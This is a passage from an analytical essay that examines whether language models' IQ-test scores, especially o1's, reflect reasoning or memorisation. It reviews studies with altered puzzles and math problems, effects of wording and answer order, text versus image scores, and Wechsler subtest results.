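Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reported similar results early in 2024 and published a fuller study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, that November. For the letter-string problems, they recruited 263 people and tested three GPT models. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, but all three models did worse with the altered alphabets, especially the symbols.

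Other problems also required the solver to apply the rule to a different kind of string, such as one with doubled letters or in reverse order. The table shows the percentage of right answers, averaged over the normal and altered alphabets.

| Extra differences between the two strings | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
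| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

People's lead is largest in the first row. On the hardest problems, everyone did badly even with the normal alphabet, so shuffling it made little further difference. So most of the evidence that models depended on the familiar alphabet comes from the easy problems.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already replied to the earlier critiques in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because a solver has to work out the letters' positions in the list to see that one comes two places after another. Language models are known to count badly, so the team tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. It used them to look up each letter's position and solved 70 of 120 altered problems,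 about as well as the 196 people who took the same kind of test. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. The result was almost the same with a new alphabet that the team invented, so GPT-4 had not simply memorised Hodel and West's published problems.

Lewis and Mitchell answered that the puzzles do not require counting. The example above can be solved by finding e in the list and reading off the next letter. When they asked GPT-4 directly for the next letter in an altered alphabet, it was right every time, and it was nearly as good at naming the letter before. Yet it solved fewer than half of the simplest analogies. Difficulty with counting is therefore a poor explanation for failures on steps of one letter, though it remains plausible for steps of two.

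The reply's design also leaves unclear whether code or written reasoning made the difference. Webb and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning as well. Testing GPT-4 with written reasoning but no code would have separated the two effects.

Their error count shows where the code helped. It covers 20 problems of each type, half with steps of one letter and half with steps of two.

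| Type of problem | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with a later one | 19 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 18 |
| Replace the first letter with an earlier one | 16 |
| Extend the sequence | 11 |
| Put two swapped letters back in order | 6 |
| Replace a letter that does not belong | 0 |

Code helped little with the last two types, as Lewis and Mitchell pointed out. But GPT-4's score of zero is harsh, because in 16 of those 20 problems its answer followed a different rule that also fitted the example. People make such mistakes too, and Webb and colleagues report that people's results across the problem types were broadly similar.

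The reply therefore shows that GPT-4 could find many of the rules in an unfamiliar alphabet when given the chance to work through the problem. It does not support the original claim about GPT-3, which had answered without such help. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately excluded reasoning models, so their results are more relevant to GPT-4's IQ-equivalent score of 85 than to o1's 120.

### Moving the empty cell in a matrix

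Lewis and Mitchell also altered a kind of matrix puzzle. Webb's team had invented digit matrices as a text version of Raven's puzzles, with numbers in place of shapes:

[2] [3] [4]

[3] [4] [5]

[4] [5] [ ]

The numbers rise by one along each row, so the missing number is 6. Harder versions combine up to three rules or use logical ones, such as a third cell that contains every digit from the first two. Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell in one alteration and replaced the digits with symbols in another. They gave the original and altered puzzles to 301 people, each of whom saw only one kind.

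| | Original | Empty cell moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Both models beat people on the original puzzles but fell far behind them when the empty cell moved. GPT-4's score fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%, which gives a familiarity effect of 33.3 + 5.6 = 38.9 percentage points. This comparison is better evidence than the drop in the models' scores alone, because the altered puzzles were clearly no harder for people. GPT-4 had not misunderstood the layout, since it located the empty cell correctly in all nine trial grids.

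A likely reason is that language models learn to continue text, which helps when the empty cell is the last one. When a cell in the middle is empty, the model also has to use what comes after it. The models had to give only the answer, so they could not fill in the grid step by step. o1 can work step by step, and might lose much less accuracy.

Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference, which suggests that GPT-4 had learned rules that did not depend on particular digits. It also supports the expectation that o1 would cope if someone replaced triangles with stars. But a model can keep its score when the symbols change and still depend heavily on the usual layout. GPT-4's drop of 33 percentage points would be nearly 12 right answers on a 35-puzzle test. By the rule of thumb for the public test, that is 35 IQ points, as large as the gap between GPT-4's score and o1's.

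Matrix tests usually leave the bottom right cell empty. Lott could check whether this convention helped o1 by describing the same puzzles with a different cell missing and writing new answer options to match. As a control, people could take the altered puzzles in picture form.

### New numbers in old problems

Most of the altered items that researchers have given to o1 itself are math problems. The main results of these studies don't include human scores, so the argument that the altered problems are as hard as the originals depends on how the researchers changed them.

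In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, the public set of school arithmetic problems, and replaced the names and numbers with variables. They then generated 50 versions of each question, keeping the new numbers close to the original range and the solution steps the same. They also made versions with one or two added conditions, such as a discount on a phone bill above $10, or with an irrelevant detail. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

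| Version | o1-preview | o1-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.0% | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| New names and numbers | 92.7% | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| One more condition | 95.4% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Two more conditions | 94.0% | 89.1% | 88.0% |
| An irrelevant detail | 77.4% | 66.0% | 63.1% |

Of the 25 models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, 21 did better on the original questions than on the average altered set, which the researchers take as a hint of contamination. The evidence is weak for o1-preview. Its scores on the 50 altered sets had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and its original score was 1.8 standard deviations above their average. By chance alone, it should score that high on about two of the 50 sets. o1-mini did slightly better with new numbers than on the original questions. The researchers also acknowledge that their results are not statistically significant under a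 different test that other authors prefer.

Extra conditions did not hurt o1-preview either, whereas GPT-4o lost seven points with two of them. If o1-preview had been repeating memorised solutions, it should have done worse on the longer problems. It could evidently solve problems of this difficulty itself.

The results were worse for harder problems. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) collects 522 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, and includes programs that generate variations of 100 of them. One original problem is to find how many points in a grid running from 0 to 2011 cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 10,053. In the variation, the grid runs to 4680 and the answer is 23,398. The same argument gives 5n − 2 for any grid running to n, so the variation is no harder for someone who understands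 the argument, but a model that has only memorized "10,053" will get it wrong.

o1-preview solved 41.9% of the 522 originals, more than twice as many as GPT-4o. It did worse on the variations, but the paper is inconsistent about how much worse. The abstract gives a drop of 19.6%, and calls this a relative decrease of 46.8%. That second figure is 19.6 divided by 41.9, so it compares a drop on the 100 varied problems with the score on all 522. The results section instead gives 17% for o1-preview and 36% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had solved only 19% of the originals, so those drops are probably relative too. On either account, o1-preview's drop was too large for chance to explain easily.

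If o1 lost the same share of its 25 right answers on altered Mensa puzzles, a 17% relative drop would lower its score by about 13 IQ points, and a 46.8% drop would lower it by 35. These figures only illustrate the scale, because Putnam problems and their solutions have circulated for decades and probably appeared far more often in o1's training data than solutions to the Mensa puzzles.

Of the 100 variations, 37 changed both the constants and the names of the variables. The other 63 changed only the names and the wording, so the original answer was still right. A model that had memorised the answer to one of those 63 could still have given it, which would make the drop smaller than the true effect of memory.

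To imitate contamination, Gulati and colleagues trained a model on original Putnam problems. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on altered versions. Comparing the two scores after training would show a gap of 47 points, although training had raised the score on the originals by 57. Because contamination can raise both scores, a small gap doesn't prove that a model is free of it. There was also a gap of 11 points before the training, either because the model had already seen some Putnam problems or because the altered versions are slightly harder.

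### Small changes that require a different answer

o1-preview was much less reliable when Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant detail. In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another, o1-preview calculated what some school supplies would have cost the year before, because the question mentioned that prices had been 10% lower then. The question asked for the price now.

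The irrelevant detail lowered o1-preview's score by 15 percentage points compared with the versions that had only new names and numbers. The researchers conclude that models match patterns rather than genuinely reason. Another possible explanation is that the problems contain a trap. Pupils learn that every number in a word problem is usually there for a reason, and some would subtract the five kiwis too. Mirzadeh and colleagues say what they would expect of a pupil who understood the mathematics, but they give no pupils' results for comparison. The drop shows that o1-preview was easy to distract, but not whether it was easier to distract than a person.

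Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, changed the puzzles more drastically. Their annotators collected well-known Chinese puzzles, mostly at elementary-school level, and altered a few words so that each needed a completely different solution. In one, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the solver has to work out when they meet. The answer is 300/130 hours, or about 2.3. In the altered version, the cars drive in opposite directions and never meet.

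The December 2024 version of the full o1 solved 86.1% of the original text puzzles and 29.9% of the altered ones. This drop is much larger than in the mathematical studies, but it measures something slightly different. The annotators chose originals that leading models could already solve, which guaranteed high scores on the originals. They also changed the reasoning that each puzzle required, so the comparison doesn't control for difficulty. A careful person may read "opposite directions" as a mistake and answer the question that the writer probably meant.

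Yan and colleagues tested that last explanation by telling the models that the problems contained no mistakes and that they should follow the literal wording. o1's score on the altered puzzles rose to 41.0%, and adding the original puzzle with its solution as an example raised it to 49.4%. So o1 had taken some of the changes for typing errors, or had not read closely enough, but it missed about half of the puzzles even with fairly heavy hints. On altered puzzles with no solution, such as finding an odd ball with an inaccurate balance, it scored only 14% without help. Its score rose to 27% with the instruction, although being told that nothing was wrong with the question may have been confusing in these cases.

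The researchers accept that brain-teasers can trick people too. Without people's scores on both versions, it is impossible to tell how much of o1's drop comes from a weakness in the model and how much from tricks that would also fool people.

The picture puzzles are closer to an IQ test. Many use famous optical illusions, and the altered versions change the question so that the usual explanation no longer fits. o1 scored 90.2% on the originals and 18.6% on the altered versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower than o1 on the originals (63.2%) but higher on the altered versions (38.2%). Yan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models often began by naming the illusion. Recognising it helped them answer the original question but misled them when the question changed.

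This is a useful model for a test of the Mensa puzzles. A tester could change one or two cells in each puzzle so that it looked almost the same but had a different correct answer. If o1 had memorised written solutions, it would tend to choose the old answer. People who had never seen the originals could not be misled by them, so their results could show whether the new puzzles were equally difficult.

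### Common and rare versions of a task

Another way to alter a task is to choose a less common version that takes the same steps. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview this way in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "omf". The decoding method is the same, but a shift of 13 is much more common on the internet. The researchers also compared alphabetical with reverse alphabetical order, and acronyms made from the first letters of words with acronyms made from the second.

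Earlier models did much better on the common versions of at least some tasks than on the rare ones. For o1-preview the difference had almost disappeared, and it formed 100% of the ordinary acronyms correctly and 99.9% of the unusual ones. Scores this close to perfect leave little room for a difference to show, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was clearly better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also decoded the common cipher better than the rare one when the hidden message was an unlikely sequence of words.

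The probability of the answer had a stronger effect. In the cipher task, o1-preview was right 92% of the time when the hidden message was the most probable kind of text, and 47% of the time when it was the least probable. It also tended to write more intermediate steps for improbable answers. The letters need the same shift in either case, so the rule is no harder to apply, and the experiment shows that o1-preview did not rely purely on it. The same may be true of people, who can use the sense of a sentence to guess a difficult word and would probably find the likely messages easier too.

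These results are closer to what Lott's test requires than most of the mathematical ones are, because they involve applying simple rules. They suggest that o1 can handle an unusual rule if the puzzle is otherwise easy, but struggles when several things are unusual or demanding at once. The later puzzles in a matrix test combine rules, so practice with common rules would help most there.

### Results from newer models

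Models released since o1 still do best on familiar material. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compares models' play on positions that are common in training data, close to it or far from it. It measures how much worse a model's moves are than the best available, in hundredths of a pawn. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, this loss fell by 70% on the common positions, 11% on the nearby ones and 6% on the distant ones. All the models used the least reasoning available to them, so the results give little evidence of how a model performs when it works through a problem at length.

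GPT-5 improved on every kind of position when the researchers allowed it more reasoning. They still concluded that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, but that conclusion depends on how they measured the gain. Suppose reasoning cuts the loss from 100 to 40 on common positions and from 800 to 600 on distant ones (invented figures). The relative gain is larger on the common positions (60% against 25%), but the absolute gain is larger on the distant ones (200 points against 60). The researchers chose relative gains because the starting losses were so different. In absolute terms, reasoning helped most on the unfamiliar positions, which is hard to explain if it only helps the model recall more.

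Leading models now cope better with changes to mathematics problems. *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on 96 new problems written in the style of the Putnam, though the top models did less well on the real 2024 competition. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected when the text of AIME problems was scrambled and accompanied by decoding instructions. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the scrambled prompts, and some open models lost about half of their accuracy on average. The best models can therefore handle an unfamiliar format, but the underlying mathematics was unchanged, so a remembered answer would still have been correct.

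Altered items also become less useful over time. The code for GSM-Symbolic and Putnam-AXIOM is public, so a developer can use it to generate as many practice problems as it wants. A model trained on thousands of word problems with irrelevant details will learn to look for those details, which is a real improvement but also a new kind of familiarity. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses a single shuffled alphabet for all its problems, and a later model could learn that order too. o1-preview came out a month before GSM-Symbolic, so this kind of practice did not affect its results there. A fair test of a 2026 model would need alterations that its developers had not seen.

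## What happens when the same puzzle is worded or shown differently

A tester can also change only how a puzzle is presented, by describing a picture in other words, showing the picture itself, rewording the instructions or reordering the answers. The correct answer stays the same, so a test that measured only reasoning would give the same score each time, apart from chance. o1 scored 120 on one set of descriptions, and other models' scores have changed a great deal with the presentation.

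### What the describer does for the model

In Mensa Norway's easy example, every shape is black and each row repeats one shape. Suppose the shapes are squares, circles and triangles (an invented detail) and the last cell is empty. One writer might list the cells:

> Row 1: black square, black square, black square. Row 2: black circle, black circle, black circle. Row 3: black triangle, black triangle, empty.

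Another might summarise the grid:

> Everything is black and no row mixes its shapes. The bottom row has two triangles and an empty cell.

The summary states the rule, so the model only has to find the black triangle among the options. The list of cells states no rule, but its writer has already separated the shapes from the background, seen which ones match, and decided that shape and colour matter but position within the cell does not. Someone looking at the picture has to do all of this themselves. Because the list uses the same words for matching shapes, a model could get the right answer, "black triangle", by continuing the third row in the most obvious way.

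Webb and colleagues turned Raven's puzzles into digit matrices. According to *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), they replaced each visual element with attributes such as type, size and colour and kept the relations between the cells. The paper says only that this "arguably" preserves the demands of fluid reasoning. The solver still has to find the relations, but no longer has to discover which attributes to compare.

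The choice of words matters more in harder puzzles. In some, the third picture in a row keeps only the lines that appear in exactly one of the first two. Here are two accurate descriptions of the same invented row:

| Description | First picture | Second picture | Third picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| By overall shape | A square with a diagonal | A square with a vertical line down the middle | A diagonal crossing a vertical line |
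| Line by line | Top, bottom, left, right, diagonal | Top, bottom, left, right, vertical | Diagonal, vertical |

A model given the line-by-line description can find the rule by crossing out the words that the first two lists share, but with the other description it must first break a square into four lines. Both descriptions are precise enough to draw the puzzle from, as Lott required, but a writer who knows the solution may well choose the more helpful one without meaning to.

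Text can also make a puzzle harder for people. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave nine people matrix puzzles made of strings of characters, with eight possible answers each. The participants solved 43%, while people in an earlier study solved 81% of a set of picture puzzles. The text puzzles were not translations of the pictures, and rules such as a rising number of vowels may be harder to spot. But if people also found Lott's descriptions harder than the pictures, a norm group that took the verbal test would average fewer correct answers, and o1's 25 correct answers would give it an IQ above 120.

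### Text scores and image scores

Showing puzzles as pictures can understate a model's reasoning skill. GPT-4 could not be scored on the pictures, but it scored 85 when Lott described them in words. Random guessing scores 63.5, so the descriptions probably added no more than about 21 points.

Ahrabian, Sourati and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Nonverbal Abstract Reasoning with Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, gave puzzles based on Raven's matrices to models that accept both text and images. Many models still failed when the researchers replaced the pictures with detailed descriptions, so their trouble was not only with seeing. Cohen (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Belong in Mensa?*, reports that the researchers tested 24 models and that the open ones did very badly, while GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did relatively well. Hints improved results by up to 100%,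 but a score that started low may still be low after doubling.

In April 2025, CryptoSlate reported o1 Pro's scores with the puzzles given as text and as images. On the public test, it scored 122 with text and 86 with images, a difference of 12 right answers. On the offline test, whose puzzles are unpublished, it scored 107 with text and 97 with images. That was 15 points lower than on the public test with text, but 11 points higher with images.

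If the offline test were harder or its scale stricter, the image score should have dropped too, so these are less convincing explanations for the drop with text. Memory of written solutions explains it better, because a model that misreads a picture cannot easily match it to a solution it has read. However, the offline pictures may be easier to make out, or the public descriptions may be more helpful than the offline ones.

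CryptoSlate suggested that some ways of training models on images make their reasoning less efficient. It also wrote that o3 had broken the pattern by reading images much better than its predecessors. But in June 2025, TrackingAI's scores for o3 were 133 with text and 86 with images, and the top ten models in Voronoi's ranking all received the puzzles as text.

The gap has since narrowed, judging by the image scores that Dogra gives for GPT-5.2 Pro and Pulse for GPT-5.4 Pro.

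| Date | Model | Test | Text | Images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o1 Pro | Public | 122 | 86 | 36 |
| April 2025 | o1 Pro | Offline | 107 | 97 | 10 |
| June 2025 | o3 | Public | 133 | 86 | 47 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Public | 147 | 135 | 12 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Public | 150 | 145 | 5 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Offline | 136 | 136 | 0 |

The public test's ceiling accounts for some of the narrowing. GPT-5.6's equal scores on the offline test are better evidence that it reads such pictures about as well as descriptions. In some 2026 reports, GPT-5.5 Pro scored higher with images (145) than with text (130). Badly written descriptions probably don't explain this, since GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved nearly all of the public ones. One model's results are too little evidence that images give models a general advantage.

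After o3, models still had trouble with other picture tests. Haznitrama and colleagues used 140 picture puzzles from RAVEN, a computer-generated set. Averaged over its seven layouts, GPT-5 solved 28% and Gemini 3 Pro 40%. Guessing would give 12.5%, and people average 81%. Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored 141 on the text version of the public test. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, June 2026) also reported strong verbal results and much weaker ones on visual and numerical puzzles.

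### Right rules and wrong grids

Comparing a model's explanations with its answers can help separate misreading from bad reasoning. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, made this comparison using 480 grid puzzles from ConceptARC, which are similar to the ARC Prize puzzles but simpler. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In the text version, each colour is a number from 0 to 9. The models also had to state the rule in words. The table gives the percentage of correct grids at a medium level of reasoning.

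| | Text | Images | Images, with Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | 73.0% | – |

The image scores are low partly because a single wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong, and the models often misjudged the grid's size. Even when the models could use Python to process the images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models had therefore understood many puzzles that they got wrong, which supports misreading as an explanation for o1 Pro's low image score.

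With text, the models made the opposite error. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that the puzzle's designers had not intended, compared with about 7% for people. (The researchers could not classify about a fifth of the people's rules.) One puzzle asks the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. Someone looking at the picture would not see those numbers. The rule worked on the examples but failed on the new grid.

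Beger and colleagues then replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "@". GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% on one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% on another. They suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual numbers. This was a preliminary test of one model, and GPT-4's accuracy had barely fallen when Lewis and Mitchell made a similar change to digit matrices. But on the public test, a drop of 14 percentage points would mean about five fewer right answers, or 15 IQ points. Describing the puzzles with ordinary colour words would avoid the numerical clue, though a description can supply other clues, such as the order in which it lists the shapes.

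### Instructions and answer order

Even when a puzzle is described the same way, a tester has to choose how to word the instructions and order the options. The best evidence on how reasoning models respond to these choices comes from Ku's *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026). Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 five-option questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with three sets of instructions. One asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and eliminate wrong options step by step, and the third demanded only a letter. Ku also shuffled the options and, separately, asked every question five times.

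| Model | Accuracy with three wordings | Questions that changed between right and wrong after shuffling | Same answer in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6–98.8% | 0.5% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7–97.9% | 2.4% | 94.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2–93.3% | 6.2% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 61.7–63.2% | 25.0% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.6–57.9% | 29.7% | 35.3% |

The wording of the instructions made almost no difference. Telling the models to answer with only a letter did not hurt their performance, probably because they still write out their reasoning before the final answer. An older model given that instruction would have to answer without writing out any steps.

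Shuffling changed many of the two small models' answers but hardly affected their overall accuracy, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. These models also gave different answers when Ku repeated a question unchanged, so much of the effect of shuffling may be due to chance. The strongest models scored near 100%, so their accuracy had little room to change. Ku did not test o1, which solved 71% of the Mensa puzzles and so falls between the two groups.

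A short test can make a wording effect appear where none exists. On a separate set of 77 questions, the Llama 8B model scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three wordings, a statistically significant difference. The difference disappeared on the 1,037 questions. A tester who tried three wordings once each on 35 puzzles could easily mistake chance for a wording effect.

Answer order has a clearer effect on models that reply without reasoning first. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) asked each of 1,140 MMLU questions several times, rotating the options one place each time. They set the models to choose words without randomness, and counted a question as flipped unless the model chose the same option every time, regardless of its position. The flip rate was 20% for GPT-4.1 mini, 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55% for Llama 3.1 8B. On easier science questions, GPT-4.1 mini's rate was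 6%.

A 20% flip rate would affect seven of the 35 Mensa puzzles. With an even chance of a right answer on each, the standard error would be √(7 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.3 right answers, or about 4 IQ points. This is smaller than the flip rate might suggest, because lucky and unlucky orders partly cancel out.

When Hanna and Feng told the models to reason first, GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate fell to 13% and its accuracy rose by seven percentage points. Llama's accuracy rose by a similar amount, and it almost stopped doing better when the right answer was in certain positions. But its flip rate hardly moved, and it still changed its answer on half the questions.

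The letters labelling the answer options are only part of the problem. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that reordering the options changed the models' choices even without the letters. In one example, a model switched from "Mickey Mouse" to "Bugs Bunny" although the right answer had stayed in the same position.

Removing the answer options has mixed effects. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models 200 text matrices with eight options each, then removed the options and asked them to write the missing string. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 54.0% to 60.5%, which chance could explain. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56.0% to 38.5% and Grok 4 Fast's from 69.0% to 55.5%. Both ran with reasoning switched off and may have relied more on eliminating wrong options. People averaged about the same in both formats.

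Reasoning does not always make a model less sensitive to format. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) covers a different task, rating texts on a numerical scale. The ratings depended on the scale's setup, and three open models were only slightly more consistent at their highest level of reasoning than at their lowest. Qwen3.8 27B got worse in one respect, as the share of texts it put in a different category when the scale's range changed rose from 19.1% to 22.0%. These results may not carry over to IQ tests, because a matrix puzzle has a right answer that reasoning can find.

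### How scoring exaggerates the swings

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier studies came from how the answers were scored. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 wordings and scored the answers in two ways. For the open models' multiple-choice questions, the usual method compared the probabilities the model assigned to the listed answers, regardless of what it would have written. The other method let the model reply freely and had another model judge whether the reply matched the correct answer.

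With the usual scoring method, the accuracy of Google's open model Gemma 2 on grade-school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge scored the answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but this is impossible with such a small standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 1.7.) The ranking of the open models also became much more stable with a judge. Gemma 2 could answer most of the questions, but the usual method had failed to register its correct answers.

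Human checkers broadly agreed with the judge, but their results also show a limit to this argument. They looked at 50 questions from each test and counted how often a model was right in all 12 wordings or wrong in all 12. This happened on 86% of the grade-school questions but only 52% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a very difficult science test. Wording still affected answers to hard questions, even if gains and losses partly cancelled out in the total. The later Mensa puzzles are also hard for most models, so answers to them may be the least stable.

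A program that looks for one letter in a long reply can make similar mistakes. If a model explains why option B is right but ends with "the black triangle", the program may record no answer. A tester should read a sample of the replies, especially when a model scores close to chance.

### What a tester should report

Several wordings can average out the effect of a helpful or confusing description, which repeated runs cannot. If a tester uses k wordings and runs each one n times, the standard error of the average score is:

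√(a²/k + b²/(k × n))

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 6 IQ points between wordings (an invented figure) and 8 points between runs of the same wording (the rough estimate for a single run of the public test). The average of seven runs of one wording then has a standard error of √(36 + 64/7) = 6.7 points. Running each of seven wordings once takes the same number of tests but reduces the error to √(36/7 + 64/7) = 3.8 points. With only one wording, no number of runs would bring the error below 6 points.

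TrackingAI averages seven runs, so spreading them over several wordings would take little extra computing. Most of the extra work would be writing the descriptions. Ideally, several people would write them independently without knowing the solutions, so that nobody could choose words to suit the puzzle's rule. The tester could also rotate the six answer options from run to run.

*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that results from a single prompt format can misrepresent a model's quality. A published score should therefore come with the exact instructions and descriptions, the number of wordings and runs, how much the scores varied across each, and the rule for scoring replies without a clear answer. Hanna and Feng also recommend reporting the flip rate next to accuracy. TrackingAI cannot publish the offline test's questions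 without spoiling them, but it could publish the instructions and a few retired puzzles with their descriptions, so that readers could judge how much of the solving the writer of the descriptions had already done.

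## Results from full IQ batteries and from other tests of o1

The public test contains only matrix puzzles, while a professional IQ test combines many kinds of task. For people a single kind can stand in for the rest reasonably well. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. If the correlation is r, the best guess at someone's score on a second test is:

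predicted score = 100 + r × (known score − 100)

With a correlation of r = 0.5, people who score 120 on matrix puzzles should average 110 on a vocabulary test. The standard error of the prediction is 15 × √(1 − 0.5²) = 13 points, so about two-thirds of them would score between 97 and 123. The formula only works for language models if their abilities correlate as people's do, which can be checked by giving them a full IQ battery.

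### Wechsler scores

Psychologists use the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale more than any other IQ test. Early in 2023, Eka Roivainen, a psychologist at Oulu University Hospital in Finland, gave ChatGPT part of the test's third edition and described the result in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*. ChatGPT could not take the five nonverbal subtests, and Roivainen also omitted Digit Span, which tests short-term memory. The remaining five verbal subtests covered vocabulary, general knowledge, everyday comprehension, arithmetic and what two things have in common.

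ChatGPT scored a verbal IQ of 155. On the normal curve, only about one person in 8,000 scores that high, and the test's norm group had 2,450 people, so the figure is an extrapolation, like the highest scores on the Mensa test. The scoring also favored ChatGPT, because a detailed definition earns two points and a vague one earns only one. ChatGPT's answers were so long that Roivainen began to cut them off. Roivainen had once scored lower on the same scale, mainly because of very brief answers.

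Verbal IQ and full IQ correlate highly in people, so Roivainen reasoned that ChatGPT appeared very intelligent by human standards. Yet when asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, it replied that it did not know which Sebastian the question referred to. This is only one anecdote, but the failure made Roivainen doubt that an IQ test captures everything that matters.

Later models could accept pictures, which made a broader test possible. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), by Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues at Google, reports the results of six models from 2024 on 11 subtests of the fourth edition. The team omitted the subtests that require drawing or handling blocks. Clinical psychologists scored the answers against the human norms.

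| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

On the matrix puzzle subtest of perceptual reasoning, five of the six models scored the equivalent of an IQ of 55, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90. All six scored 55 at finding the missing part of a picture.

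These profiles are far outside the human pattern. The formula predicts a perceptual reasoning score of about 120 from GPT-4o's verbal score of 141, but GPT-4o scored 58, nearly five standard errors lower. Gemini 1.5 Flash was uneven even within verbal skills, with the top score for general knowledge but a vocabulary score at the 9th percentile.

GPT-4o's three scores average 116, but even the nearest is about 25 points from that average. A test publisher would convert the average to an IQ by comparing it with people's averages, which vary less than their single scores. If the three scores correlate at 0.5 in people, their average has a standard deviation of 12.2, and 116 corresponds to an IQ of about 120. That would match o1's IQ on the public test, even though it comes from averaging very uneven scores. The average also depends heavily on which abilities the battery includes. It would be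 145.5 without perceptual reasoning and 99.5 without working memory.

The models may have scored low on the perceptual tests because they misread the pictures, as they often did on the Mensa test, so the low scores don't show that they reasoned badly. The high memory scores are also less impressive than they look, because a person who repeats a list of digits has to hold it in mind, but for a language model the list remains in the prompt.

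Haznitrama and colleagues saw the same difference in a task that requires searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones. Eleven people mainly had trouble remembering, scoring 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record but had trouble using the information they were given, and several dropped almost to zero on the hard version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the pictures, although the text contained no new information.

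### The AIQ Benchmark

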